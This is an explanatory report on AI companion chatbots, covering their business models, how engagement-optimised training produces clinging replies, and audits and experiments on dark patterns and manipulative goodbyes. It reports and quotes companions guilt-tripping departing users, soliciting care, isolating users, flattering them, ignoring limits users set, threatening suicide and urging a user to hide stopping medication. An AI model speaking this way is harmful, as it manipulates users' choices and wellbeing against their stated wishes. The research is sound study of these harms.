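# Manipulative Engagement and Reliability in AI Companion Products

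## What AI companion products are and how they earn their money

AI companion products are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. The user types or speaks, a language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) produces the reply, and the software saves details of the conversation so that the next one can continue from there. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companions, which have a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user, from assistants, which answer a question and end the session. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion by its use, as any AI system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended. The second definition is better for design because a good deal of companionship now happens in products that nobody sold as companions.

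### The products and their users

Single-companion apps, such as Replika and Nomi, centre on a one-to-one bond with a character that the user names and shapes over months. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimated in *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* that Replika had roughly 2 million monthly users in early 2024, with $24 million to $30 million in annual revenue. That estimate is now nearly three years old.

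Character platforms, such as Character.AI and Talkie, offer a large catalogue of characters, many of them made by other users, so someone can talk to a detective one evening and an anime boyfriend the next. Talkie had more than 30 million monthly users in July 2026, according to *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a market analysis on a Chinese newswire. Character.AI has shrunk from about 20 million monthly users in early 2024, according to Sacra, to about 12 million when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives a higher number, 21 million, but that counts all the accounts in the sale, including those of people who may no longer use the product.

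General assistants have far more users than either. ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users in July 2026, according to the same Chinese analysis, but only a small share of them want company from it. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February 2026 said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Four per cent of American adults is more than ten million people. Young adults are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

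Estimates of teenagers' use depend heavily on the question asked. Pew found that 12% of US teens used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, that 52% of US teens interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. The 52% includes teens who play with a character for fun, who may not be counted in Pew's 12%. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a popularity ranking, now leaves out products designed mainly for sexual content, so it misses part of the companion market.

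### What goes into one reply

Suppose a user writes to a companion called Mara at eleven at night that he has had a rough day and is going to bed. The app adds his message to the end of a much longer text before sending it to the model. This text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that describe Mara as dry, fond of old films and honest about being an AI. The app then adds a few entries from the memory store, which record that his sister is in hospital and that he started a new job on Monday, followed by the recent messages and finally the new one.

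The underlying model continues this text with a reply. A safety filter, often a separate and smaller model, checks the user's message, the reply or both, and can block the reply or replace it with a crisis line's number. The interface then shows the result, perhaps with a face, a voice and a pause that looks like typing. If the user doesn't return the next day, the notification system may send him a message in Mara's name.

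In the usual design, the underlying model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the app sends it Mara's name and history as text each time. The system prompt contains the word "dry", but what dry humour sounds like depends on the model. The persona, the stable character a user recognises by name, history, manner of speaking, values and limits, therefore comes from both the app's text and the model.

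| Layer | Who controls it | What a change can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The company that trained it, which may be a supplier to the companion's provider | Tone, humour, warmth, tendency to flatter, and how closely replies follow the system prompt |
| System prompt | The provider; on character platforms, the character's creator as well | Name, backstory, stated values and limits, instructions for handling a goodbye |
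| Memory store | The provider decides what the software saves and retrieves; users can sometimes edit or pin entries | What the companion appears to know; a failed retrieval looks like forgetting |
| Safety filter | The provider, and sometimes the model's supplier | Which subjects get through; a stricter filter can make an affectionate character seem suddenly cold |
| Interface | The provider, within the app stores' rules | How human the companion seems, and how easy it is to leave, delete or export |
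| Notifications | The provider; the user can switch them off on the phone | How often the companion makes contact first, and in what tone |

Anyone judging a product has to know which layer a bad reply came from. A plaintive line at bedtime may come from an instruction in the system prompt, a habit the underlying model shows without any instruction, or a template that a marketer wrote for the notification system. Deleting the instruction won't remove the model's habit. The control column matters too, because a provider that rents its model can rewrite Mara's prompt in an afternoon but cannot stop the supplier from withdrawing the model. Many people became familiar with this risk when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

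### Where the money comes from

Companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Providers earn money from subscriptions, in-app currency and advertising, and many combine these sources.

A subscription brings in the same amount whether the user chats for ten minutes a night or three hours. The provider earns more when users renew, and those most likely to renew are the people who open the app every day and would miss it. According to Sacra, Replika's subscription unlocks voice calls, roleplay and relationship modes. The provider is then selling closeness, and has a reason to let the free version make users want more of it.

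In-app currency ties income to use more directly. Maoxiang, a companion app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, sells a monthly plan for 25 yuan, virtual "cat food" at 100 units for one yuan, and paid story chapters. Users make small purchases in the middle of a scene. One user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months, according to Huxiu. Maoxiang has had between one and two million monthly users for most of its existence, while ByteDance's general assistant, Doubao, has more than 200 million a day. Yet in the first quarter of 2026 Maoxiang earned more than any other generative AI app on Apple's Chinese store, so a few users who care a great deal about a character can bring in more money than many who want their questions answered.

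Advertising pays by the view, so an app earns advertising money from free users only while they are using it, and every extra minute of chat makes room for another advert. Moore, who writes for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds that essentially all consumer AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions and usage charges. Companion products look like a partial exception. *7月海外AI应用市场分析* reports that Dootchi, a newer app popular in Latin America and the United States, offers its basic functions free and funds them with adverts. Tools.us.org's *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* (2026) records complaints from reviewers that frequent adverts interrupt their chats.

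Every reply uses computing power, which costs the provider money. By PYMNTS's account, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing power from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, against monthly revenue of a little over $5.3 million. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the bankruptcy court that legal costs had contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Providers therefore don't always want users to chat as much as possible. On a flat subscription, the ideal customer pays every month and writes very little. The provider's interests still differ from the user's, because a provider under cost pressure can show more adverts or move its characters to a cheaper model. Koebler describes Character.AI as having degraded its product to try to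 save money.

### How training can produce clinging that nobody wrote

Knox and colleagues name both commercial incentives and badly chosen training objectives among the causes of harmful traits in companions. As an example of the latter, they cite XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot with millions of users, which its developers explicitly optimised for engagement metrics such as session length or days returned. Optimising for such metrics can easily produce a companion that guilt-trips its users, even if its developers have no bad intentions.

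1. The underlying model has absorbed a vast amount of human writing, so it can produce many different replies to a goodbye. Most are plain. A few cling, because people in novels and chat logs sometimes cling.
2. The provider records what users do after each reply: whether they tap a thumbs-up, send another message or come back the next day.
3. Engineers turn those records into a score, often by training a second model to predict it.
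4. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a brake that stops the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.
5. The provider releases the new version, collects new records and repeats the process.

The arithmetic of the fourth step shows how hard a small advantage can pull. In the standard mathematical treatment, the training aims at a model in which

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

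where β is the strength of the brake. Take some invented numbers. Clinging replies make up 2% of the model's goodbyes, and the score is the chance that the user sends another message: 30% after a clinging reply, 10% after a plain one. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of clinging by e^4, or about 55, and the clinging share rises from 2% to 53%. With a weaker brake, β at 0.02, it passes 99%. Nobody at the company has written a clinging line, and the engineers may never have read one.

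Training can produce flattery in the same way when the score is user approval. If users on average give more thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, training makes agreement more likely, including when the user is wrong. A thumbs-up records only what the user wants at that moment. Knox and colleagues compare the problem to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit smoking.

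A provider can also select for clinging without training a model, by testing two system prompts on different groups of users and keeping whichever brings more people back.

It is much less certain how much of the clinging in real products arises this way. Knox and colleagues present their causal links as hypotheses for others to test, and they also list training text that already expresses the trait as a possible cause. A model could cling because it imitates romantic fiction, or because somebody deliberately wrote a needy character.

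### Persuasion, manipulation and dark patterns

Persuasion offers a person reasons or true information that he can weigh and reject, while manipulation bypasses his judgement through guilt, false urgency, a false belief or a known weakness. Mara is persuading the user if her reply at two in the morning points out that he has an early shift, but manipulating him if it says she will be alone in the dark once he logs off. This kind of manipulation works on people. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle, and reports of companions that made this worse by saying they were hurt or afraid.

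Many accounts of manipulation require someone who intends to manipulate, and after the training just described there may be no such person. The term "dark pattern" avoids this problem because it covers any design that alters choices or information to benefit the provider at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. An outsider can therefore look for one by examining how the design affects the user's choice and who benefits.

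Knox and colleagues judge whether something is "at the user's expense" against two baselines: a world without the companion, and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A person counts as harmed if he is worse off than he would be in either world. By the second baseline, a companion's clinging harms a lonely man if the provider could have given him the company without it, even though he may well be better off with a clinging companion than with none.

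### Three senses of reliability

For most software, reliability means that the service works when someone wants to use it. A companion also has to be reliable in two other ways.

- **Availability:** the user can reach the companion, with account and history intact.
- **Persona:** the character stays recognisable from week to week and through updates.
- **Safe behaviour:** replies stay within safe limits, including late in a long conversation and with a user in distress.

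Character.AI shows how these can conflict. Sacra's *Character.AI* reports that in October 2025 the company announced it would limit users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then bar them altogether from 25 November. Families have sued the company, saying that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). For a sixteen-year-old who had talked to the same character for a year, the safety measure ended availability, even if the character's persona stayed the same.

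Adults nearly lost their characters for a different reason, the company's bankruptcy. When the company filed, *An Update on Character.ai* (Character.AI Team, 2026) warned users that it would wind the platform down if no buyer came forward to run it. A buyer came forward, and in December *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) said that existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption, but that no under-18 accounts or their data would pass to the new owner. The sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026, and 40 state attorneys general had asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions. The sale includes the AI models, but the company did not promise that the buyer would keep using them, and a new owner facing that computing bill has an obvious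 reason to try cheaper ones.

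## How to recognise manipulative engagement in a companion

Whoever runs Character.AI next will have good reason to add features that bring users back and persuade them to pay. Most of these features look harmless on a list of product ideas. But a daily message from a companion can please one user and annoy another, and the same sentence can be friendly or manipulative depending on what triggered it. Reviewers can therefore judge these features better with a fixed set of questions than by gut feeling.

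### Four questions to ask about a feature

A dark pattern works against the user's interests. Recognising one requires knowing what the user originally wanted, so the procedure starts by establishing that.

1. What was the user trying to do? The answer should be specific to the moment: go to bed, vent about an exam, see what the app has saved about him, delete his account.
2. What did the design change? It may have removed an option or made it awkward, hidden or distorted a fact, or attached guilt or worry to one of the choices.
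3. Who gains, and who pays? Time, personal data and distress count as well as money.
4. Would the user accept the feature if someone explained it to him? The reviewer should write the explanation as one honest sentence and show it to real users.

A feature is manipulative if it gets in the way of what the user was trying to do, the provider gains from this, and the user ends up worse off. Explaining the feature to users helps most when nobody is sure whether they end up worse off.

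*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports a clear case of manipulative engagement. A young woman said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued, and that she then had to win him back. Arguing quickly used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay for more. She was trying to make peace with a character she was fond of, and the design made this take many messages. The provider gained a sale, while she lost money and was upset by the quarrel. It is hard to imagine her agreeing to this if the provider had honestly told her, "Your boyfriend blocks you when you argue, and winning him back uses up your free messages."

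But users often disagree about an explanation. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day for *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* and had 22 adults chat with it over several weeks. They then showed each participant Day's hidden workings: a psychological profile of the participant, advice on how to handle them, saved memories, and goals for the conversations. All 22 saw their chats differently afterwards. One was glad the goals had kept Day from being dull. Another concluded Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". A third said nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. When users disagree like this, a setting each user can change makes more sense than a majority vote.

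Understanding a feature doesn't make people immune to it either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research in which users who recognised manipulative design still reported that it influenced them. If users object to a feature once they understand it, that is strong evidence against it, but their approval is weaker evidence for it, especially if the feature plainly makes them lose sleep or money.

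### Why the procedure ignores intent

None of the four questions is about whether anyone meant to manipulate the user. Training can produce clingy behaviour that nobody scripted, and Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, likewise expect harmful patterns to emerge as by-products of optimising for revenue. Outside reviewers also usually have no access to the company's internal discussions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent can be imputed to an AI system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, much as foreseeable harm matters in negligence law. A company can foresee many of these effects by reading its own chat logs.

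One objection to defining manipulation by its effects alone is that the definition covers too much. Nearly everything good about a companion brings users back, and the provider gains each time. The same definition would make a good thriller a dark pattern if it kept people up at night. Several researchers therefore use narrower definitions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats manipulation as a matter of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, explain that including intent separates purposeful manipulation from the incidental kind. They cite a definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see.

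The objection is sound for questions of blame or punishment, since a company that set out to exploit lonely people deserves worse than one that failed to check its training. It is less convincing as a guide to which features to remove. A narrow definition can miss the guilt trip, the most typical companion tactic, because a plea to stay is open about its purpose. Franklin and colleagues themselves cite guilt trips as a case where covertness is a poor test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes inducing guilt in its opening list of manipulative tactics.

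The thriller passes the four questions. Its reader wanted an exciting book, it doesn't limit his choices or mislead him about what he bought, and he wouldn't mind learning that the author had tried to make it hard to put down. A witty companion passes for the same reasons. In other cases, reasonable people disagree about whether the user loses anything, and an audit of five popular apps gives some idea of how common these cases are.

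### What an audit of five apps found

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The researchers started with more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the characters. One researcher followed a script on factory-reset Android phones while recording the session.

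The script had three rounds. In the first, the researcher opened an account and created a character. In the second, they went through everything the free version offered, including settings, shops and minigames, and sent the character a few messages. In the third, they bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent and how the character behaved when the user returned.

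The whole team annotated the first round to agree on the method. In later rounds, two people annotated each app separately and compared their annotations. They worked from set questions, such as whether a screen omits a choice it should offer or makes "agree" more prominent than "disagree".

| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
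| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

Information-flow patterns hide, delay or distort something the user needs to know. Of the 87 instances, 54 involved missing or unclear information, and only seven were obviously false statements. Choice-architecture patterns limit the user's options or favour one over the others. Just over half of these were layouts that made one option more prominent, such as a large "subscribe" button with a small "X" for declining.

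Each of the five apps had between 50 and 63 dark patterns of all kinds. These counts don't measure severity, so a small "X" can add as much to the total as Linky's slot machines.

Anthropomorphism, meaning design that makes the character seem human, accounted for 171 of the audit's 575 annotations. The most common form presented the character as having inner states such as emotions or hunger. Anthropomorphism isn't a dark pattern in itself, and in the app-store reviews that Rauh and colleagues sampled, slightly more people praised humanlike features than complained about them. Of the 171 annotations, 84 concerned text or images that the model had generated and 67 concerned the interface, so changing the interface alone would leave much of the anthropomorphism in place.

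The annotators disagreed about only 4 of the information-flow patterns and 8 of the choice-architecture ones. They disagreed about 11 of the 89 "other" patterns, twice the average rate. These disagreements were often about degree, such as whether it is a dark pattern to pay users in-app currency for inviting friends, to lock features until the user reaches a certain level, or to have a character say thank you after a purchase. The grey area looks fairly small on this evidence, but the annotators were colleagues who had developed the questions together. A provider and its critics would probably disagree more.

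A new user also sees only part of a companion. The short walk-throughs couldn't show how a character behaves after months of nightly conversation, or what unlocks at higher levels. The researcher signed up as a man looking for female characters, and other users may get different treatment. The findings date from November 2025 and describe the apps' design without measuring its effect on users.

### Levels, rewards and paid memories

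Linky, Paradot and Replika assign levels to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". In Paradot the user collects "relationship points". The provider decides which actions earn progress, so it can reward whatever makes money and present that progress as closeness.

The same three apps give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this reward on its subscription screen, so users who collect it are likely to see the subscription offers again. Linky and Paradot also reward users for switching on notifications. Games researchers call this "playing by appointment", because the game's design sets when players should return. Rauh and colleagues found some form of it in all five apps. Those without a daily reward used other nudges, such as a notification or a character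 who expresses worry when the user has been away.

All five also sell their own currency, such as Maoxiang's "cat food". This makes it harder for users to notice how much real money they are spending, and often leaves them with a small balance they can't use outside the app. In Linky, users can spend the currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity, which is effectively gambling.

Paradot's paywall shows how a feature that sounds caring can be used to sell an upgrade. The app tells the user that it is creating memories, but doesn't tell him that he must upgrade to see them until he is curious enough to tap. Showing the price from the start would fix the delay, but the provider would still be charging him to read notes about himself.

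### Patterns that exploit the relationship

Points and rewards can work on anyone who plays games, but other patterns work only because the user cares about the character. Chen and Hiniker call these relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit the human impulse to build and maintain relationships so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. An early example, from before generative AI, is a pop-up that makes people feel bad for declining an offer.

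Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Maoxiang, and others used ChatGPT, Claude or another general assistant.

Participants described companions that manufactured intimacy by pushing the relationship forward, agreeing with everything, and talking as if they lived in the user's world. One woman's romance began when her assistant added a line to an essay thanking "my human partner". Another woman, travelling alone, sent her companion a photo. It recommended a nearby restaurant and later said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew this was made up but still felt less lonely.

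They also described companions that fostered co-dependency by asking for reassurance. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he found himself comforting it. One woman's companion asked her again and again whether she really loved him. Others ended almost every message with a question, so the conversation never reached a natural stop.

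Some companions ignored limits users had set. One woman told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised and then started again. Another woman had told her companion about her real boyfriend. When she visited his city, she received notifications asking why she was with someone else. In the worst case, a character threatened suicide when the user tried to break up with it.

A sample of sixteen people can show that these things happen, but not how often. A few had already posted publicly about their relationships, and twelve of the thirteen who shared chats chose the excerpts themselves. Interviews and chat excerpts also can't establish Chen and Hiniker's conclusion that companions "are designed to hold onto" their users, because a jealous message may come from the underlying model without anyone having designed it.

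Hiniker and colleagues list seven relationship-based patterns. They draw on interviews with people in AI relationships, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI personas.

| Pattern | What the companion does | What it exploits | How the provider can profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baiting | Starts quarrels or makes false accusations | The urge to defend oneself and make up | Quarrels use up free messages |
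| Isolating | Suggests that friends and family won't understand | The wish for secure closeness | The user pays to keep his main source of support |
| Manufacturing intimacy | Makes "confessions" and treats ordinary remarks as brave ones | The way people bond by sharing vulnerable things | Subscriptions, and personal details for targeted adverts |
| Endless coaxing | Follows each answer with another question or offer | The habit of keeping a conversation going | More adverts, or a quicker route to the message limit |
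| Soliciting care | Claims to be lonely, insecure or in need | Empathy | Virtual gifts and more time in the app |
| Excessive validation | Praises and agrees regardless of the facts | The wish to feel understood | Renewals |
| Gaslighting | Makes the user doubt his own judgement | Trust in authority and in close partners | The user pays for answers he no longer trusts himself to find |

The list is meant as a starting point. Its last column is partly guesswork, because users reported paywalls during quarrels, but the example of a provider selling a character's secrets is hypothetical. Gaslighting is the least convincing entry. In the main example, a Character.AI persona encouraged a user to stop taking medication she disliked and to hide this from her parents. That is dangerous, but it looks more like telling her what she wanted to hear than gaslighting.

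### When users call it addiction

Some people feel unable to stop even though no character is begging them to stay. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three types, though many of the entries fitted none of them clearly:

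- Escapist Roleplay (125 entries): the user becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and prefers them to daily life.
- Pseudosocial Companion (86 entries): the user is attached to a chatbot as if it were a real partner or friend.
- Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13 entries): the user can't stop asking questions and looking things up.

Symptoms came up in 197 of the posts. Of those, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described chatbots interfering with other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. These figures can't show how common the problem is, because Shen and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". Critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful diagnosis, citing a lack of evidence that people's lives suffer. The posts do describe neglected schoolwork and repeated failed attempts to quit, but nobody examined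 the people who wrote them.

Roleplayers, the largest group, described being able to get exactly the story they wanted, immediately and without end. Shen and colleagues associate this with two design features, customisation and the ability to run many chats at once. Neither is a dark pattern, since both help users do what they came to do. A product can therefore pass the four questions on every feature and still take over some people's evenings, so a provider also has to look at what happens to its heaviest users.

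Companion attachments, by contrast, often involved agreeable replies and emotional pressure. Shen and colleagues quote a message in which Character.AI warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". The last five words add guilt but no information. Reviewers can test any message by removing the emotional phrase and checking whether the user loses any information.

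### Four hard cases

A woman tells her companion about a job interview, and that evening it messages her, "How did the interview go?" A friend might write the same thing. One of Yun and colleagues' participants enjoyed Day's follow-up questions about her working day, while another found it unsettling how much Day remembered. The message is fine if the woman has agreed to check-ins and the date of the interview triggered it, but it is a dark pattern if the software detected that she hadn't opened the app for a day and searched its stored memories of her for something she would find hard to ignore. A tester can often tell which by mentioning an interview and then chatting about something else on the afternoon it takes place. If the question never arrives, the trigger is probably the user's absence.

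Possessive characters are harder to judge because some users ask for them. Linky has a "Yandere" category for obsessive and sometimes violent love interests. Two of Rauh and colleagues' annotators couldn't agree on a similar case, in which a user had set a character to be "flirty" and it kept steering an innocent conversation towards sex. A user who picks a jealous character has agreed to jealousy in the story, but not to notifications about her real boyfriend or objections to what she wears to a real party. The character should also drop the behaviour as soon as she steps out of the story and asks. A provider also can't assume that everyone who chats with a possessive character wanted one. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had picked a character from a book she hadn't read, and he seemed like a gentleman at first.

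"I missed you" is false in the usual design, because the model produces nothing for that character between conversations. Replika goes further by showing a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Many users know this is fiction and enjoy it, although five of the 22 participants in Yun and colleagues' study objected when Day claimed to do physical things such as making coffee. "I missed you" does little harm as a greeting to someone who has chosen a romantic story and come back of his own accord, though "It's good to talk to you again" would work as well and be more honest. When the app sends "I missed you" as a notification to someone who has stayed away, it is a dark pattern, because it uses a false claim of suffering to bring him back.

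A streak counter shows how many days in a row someone has used the app. It may help a man who wants to practise Spanish with his companion every evening. If he only wants company when he feels low, it gives him a reason to open the app on days when he is fine. He may like the counter even if it is manipulative, so a reviewer should look at what happens when he misses a day. A counter that quietly starts again at one, and that he can switch off, is harmless. It becomes manipulative if he loses currency or relationship points, if he has to pay to restore the streak, or if the character sounds hurt. Streaks can also work against the provider. One person in Shen and colleagues' sample was counting days without chatbots, and woke from a dream about using one convinced that the streak was over.

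## What companions say when users try to leave

Reviewers often have to guess what a user wants, but rarely when the user says goodbye. If a user writes that he is going to bed, a reply that delays him works against a wish he has just stated. Software can also detect goodbyes easily. Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer AI at Harvard Business School, described a goodbye in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) as "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app". He said a company whose app earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that signal.

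*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports five studies of what happens when users try to leave: a count of how often people say goodbye, an audit of six apps, and three experiments.

### How often people say goodbye

Most users close the app without saying goodbye. The researchers searched real conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008. The rate was 11.5% in 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 11.8% in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

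Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, and over 50% of the longest ones did. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because the search covered whole conversations and longer ones have more places for a "bye" to appear. Even so, the people who talk longest are most likely to see how a companion responds to a goodbye.

### The audit of six apps

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers saved the reply. They repeated this 200 times per app, with a new account or conversation each time so that no memories carried over. Two researchers sorted the replies by hand and agreed on nearly all of them. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes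 "real farewells", although the user was simulated.

They found six tactics. The counts below come from the 1,000 goodbyes sent to the five apps other than Flourish. The counts total more than the 374 manipulative replies, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Replies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 128 |
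| Neediness ("emotional neglect" in the paper) | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | Pushes the user to answer a question | 74 |
| Curiosity hook ("fear of missing out" in the paper) | Hints at something the user will miss | 58 |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back or refusing to let him go | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 12 |

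PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative farewells, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish had none.

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is 374 out of 1,000 farewells, which excludes Flourish. Including Flourish's 200 farewells, none of which drew a manipulative reply, lowers it to 31.2%. Excluding Flourish is defensible, since the researchers picked it as a contrast and expected it to behave well, but their abstract applies the 37% to all 1,200 farewells. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* reported 43%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. All these averages weight each app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

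If people say goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and 37.4% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, about 4% to 9% of conversations include a manipulative farewell. Someone who chats every night would get between one and three a month. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two sets of figures come from mostly different products.

Flourish shows that a companion can end a conversation without any of these tactics, but it is harder to say why it did. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, focuses on mental health, and sold no premium extras at the time, and one app can't show which of these mattered. Advertising doesn't explain the differences among the other five apps. Chai carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carried none and had more than twice Chai's rate. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular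 characters at random. Some of those characters may try to keep users from leaving because their creators wrote them that way, or because users like it.

### What each reply did to people who were leaving

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants that the required time was over and asked them to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with one of six replies chosen at random, five from the audit and one an ordinary goodbye. Participants could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

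| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye: "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
| Premature exit (leaving too soon): "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
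| Pressure: "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Restraint: "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Curiosity hook: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did, and the curiosity hook did so by a wide margin. The "up to 14×" figure in the abstract and much of the press coverage comes from the curiosity hook and refers only to messages. It is the relative increase from 0.23 messages after the ordinary goodbye to 3.60 after the hook, and (3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 is a little over 14. People sent almost 16 times as many messages after the hook as after the ordinary goodbye, but stayed only about six times as long.

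The absolute effect is less dramatic than the ratio. The hook added about three and a half messages and 82 seconds. The messages averaged fewer than five words, and a typical one was something like "Sure what is it?" Almost nobody wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye, so even a short exchange produces a very large ratio. A hook also practically requires an answer, because users can't find out what the "one more thing" is without asking.

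Eighty-two seconds on one night hardly matters to one user unless it happens at every goodbye, but it adds up to a good deal of extra viewing for an app that shows adverts to millions of people.

### Why people stayed

People may have stayed simply because they were enjoying the chat. To check this, the researchers asked participants how curious, angry and guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how interested they had been in a pleasant chat. They then tested whether each reply had changed a feeling, and whether people who felt it more strongly kept chatting for longer.

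Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This is consistent with people stopping to object and then leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects, although people probably feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they started talking to 15 minutes earlier.

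A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the curiosity hook and the ordinary goodbye, and it gives clearer evidence on enjoyment. On a 100-point scale, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68, while enjoyment was about 57 either way. The hook is therefore hard to defend by the questions in the previous section. The user had said he was leaving, the provider gained his time, and he expected no more enjoyment than if Jessie had let him go.

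The evidence for anger is weaker. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these people were polite and only 15% reacted negatively, while three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another, after Jessie described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Politeness may account for much of the extra chat, but the questionnaire did not measure it.

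The second experiment also had half the people chat for five minutes before the goodbye and half for fifteen, and the hook worked equally well on both groups. This makes sense if the hook depends on missing information, since a stranger who says "one more thing" can make people as curious as a friend can. Closeness may still matter, because fifteen minutes is too short to form a relationship and the experiment didn't test neediness, which should depend much more on affection.

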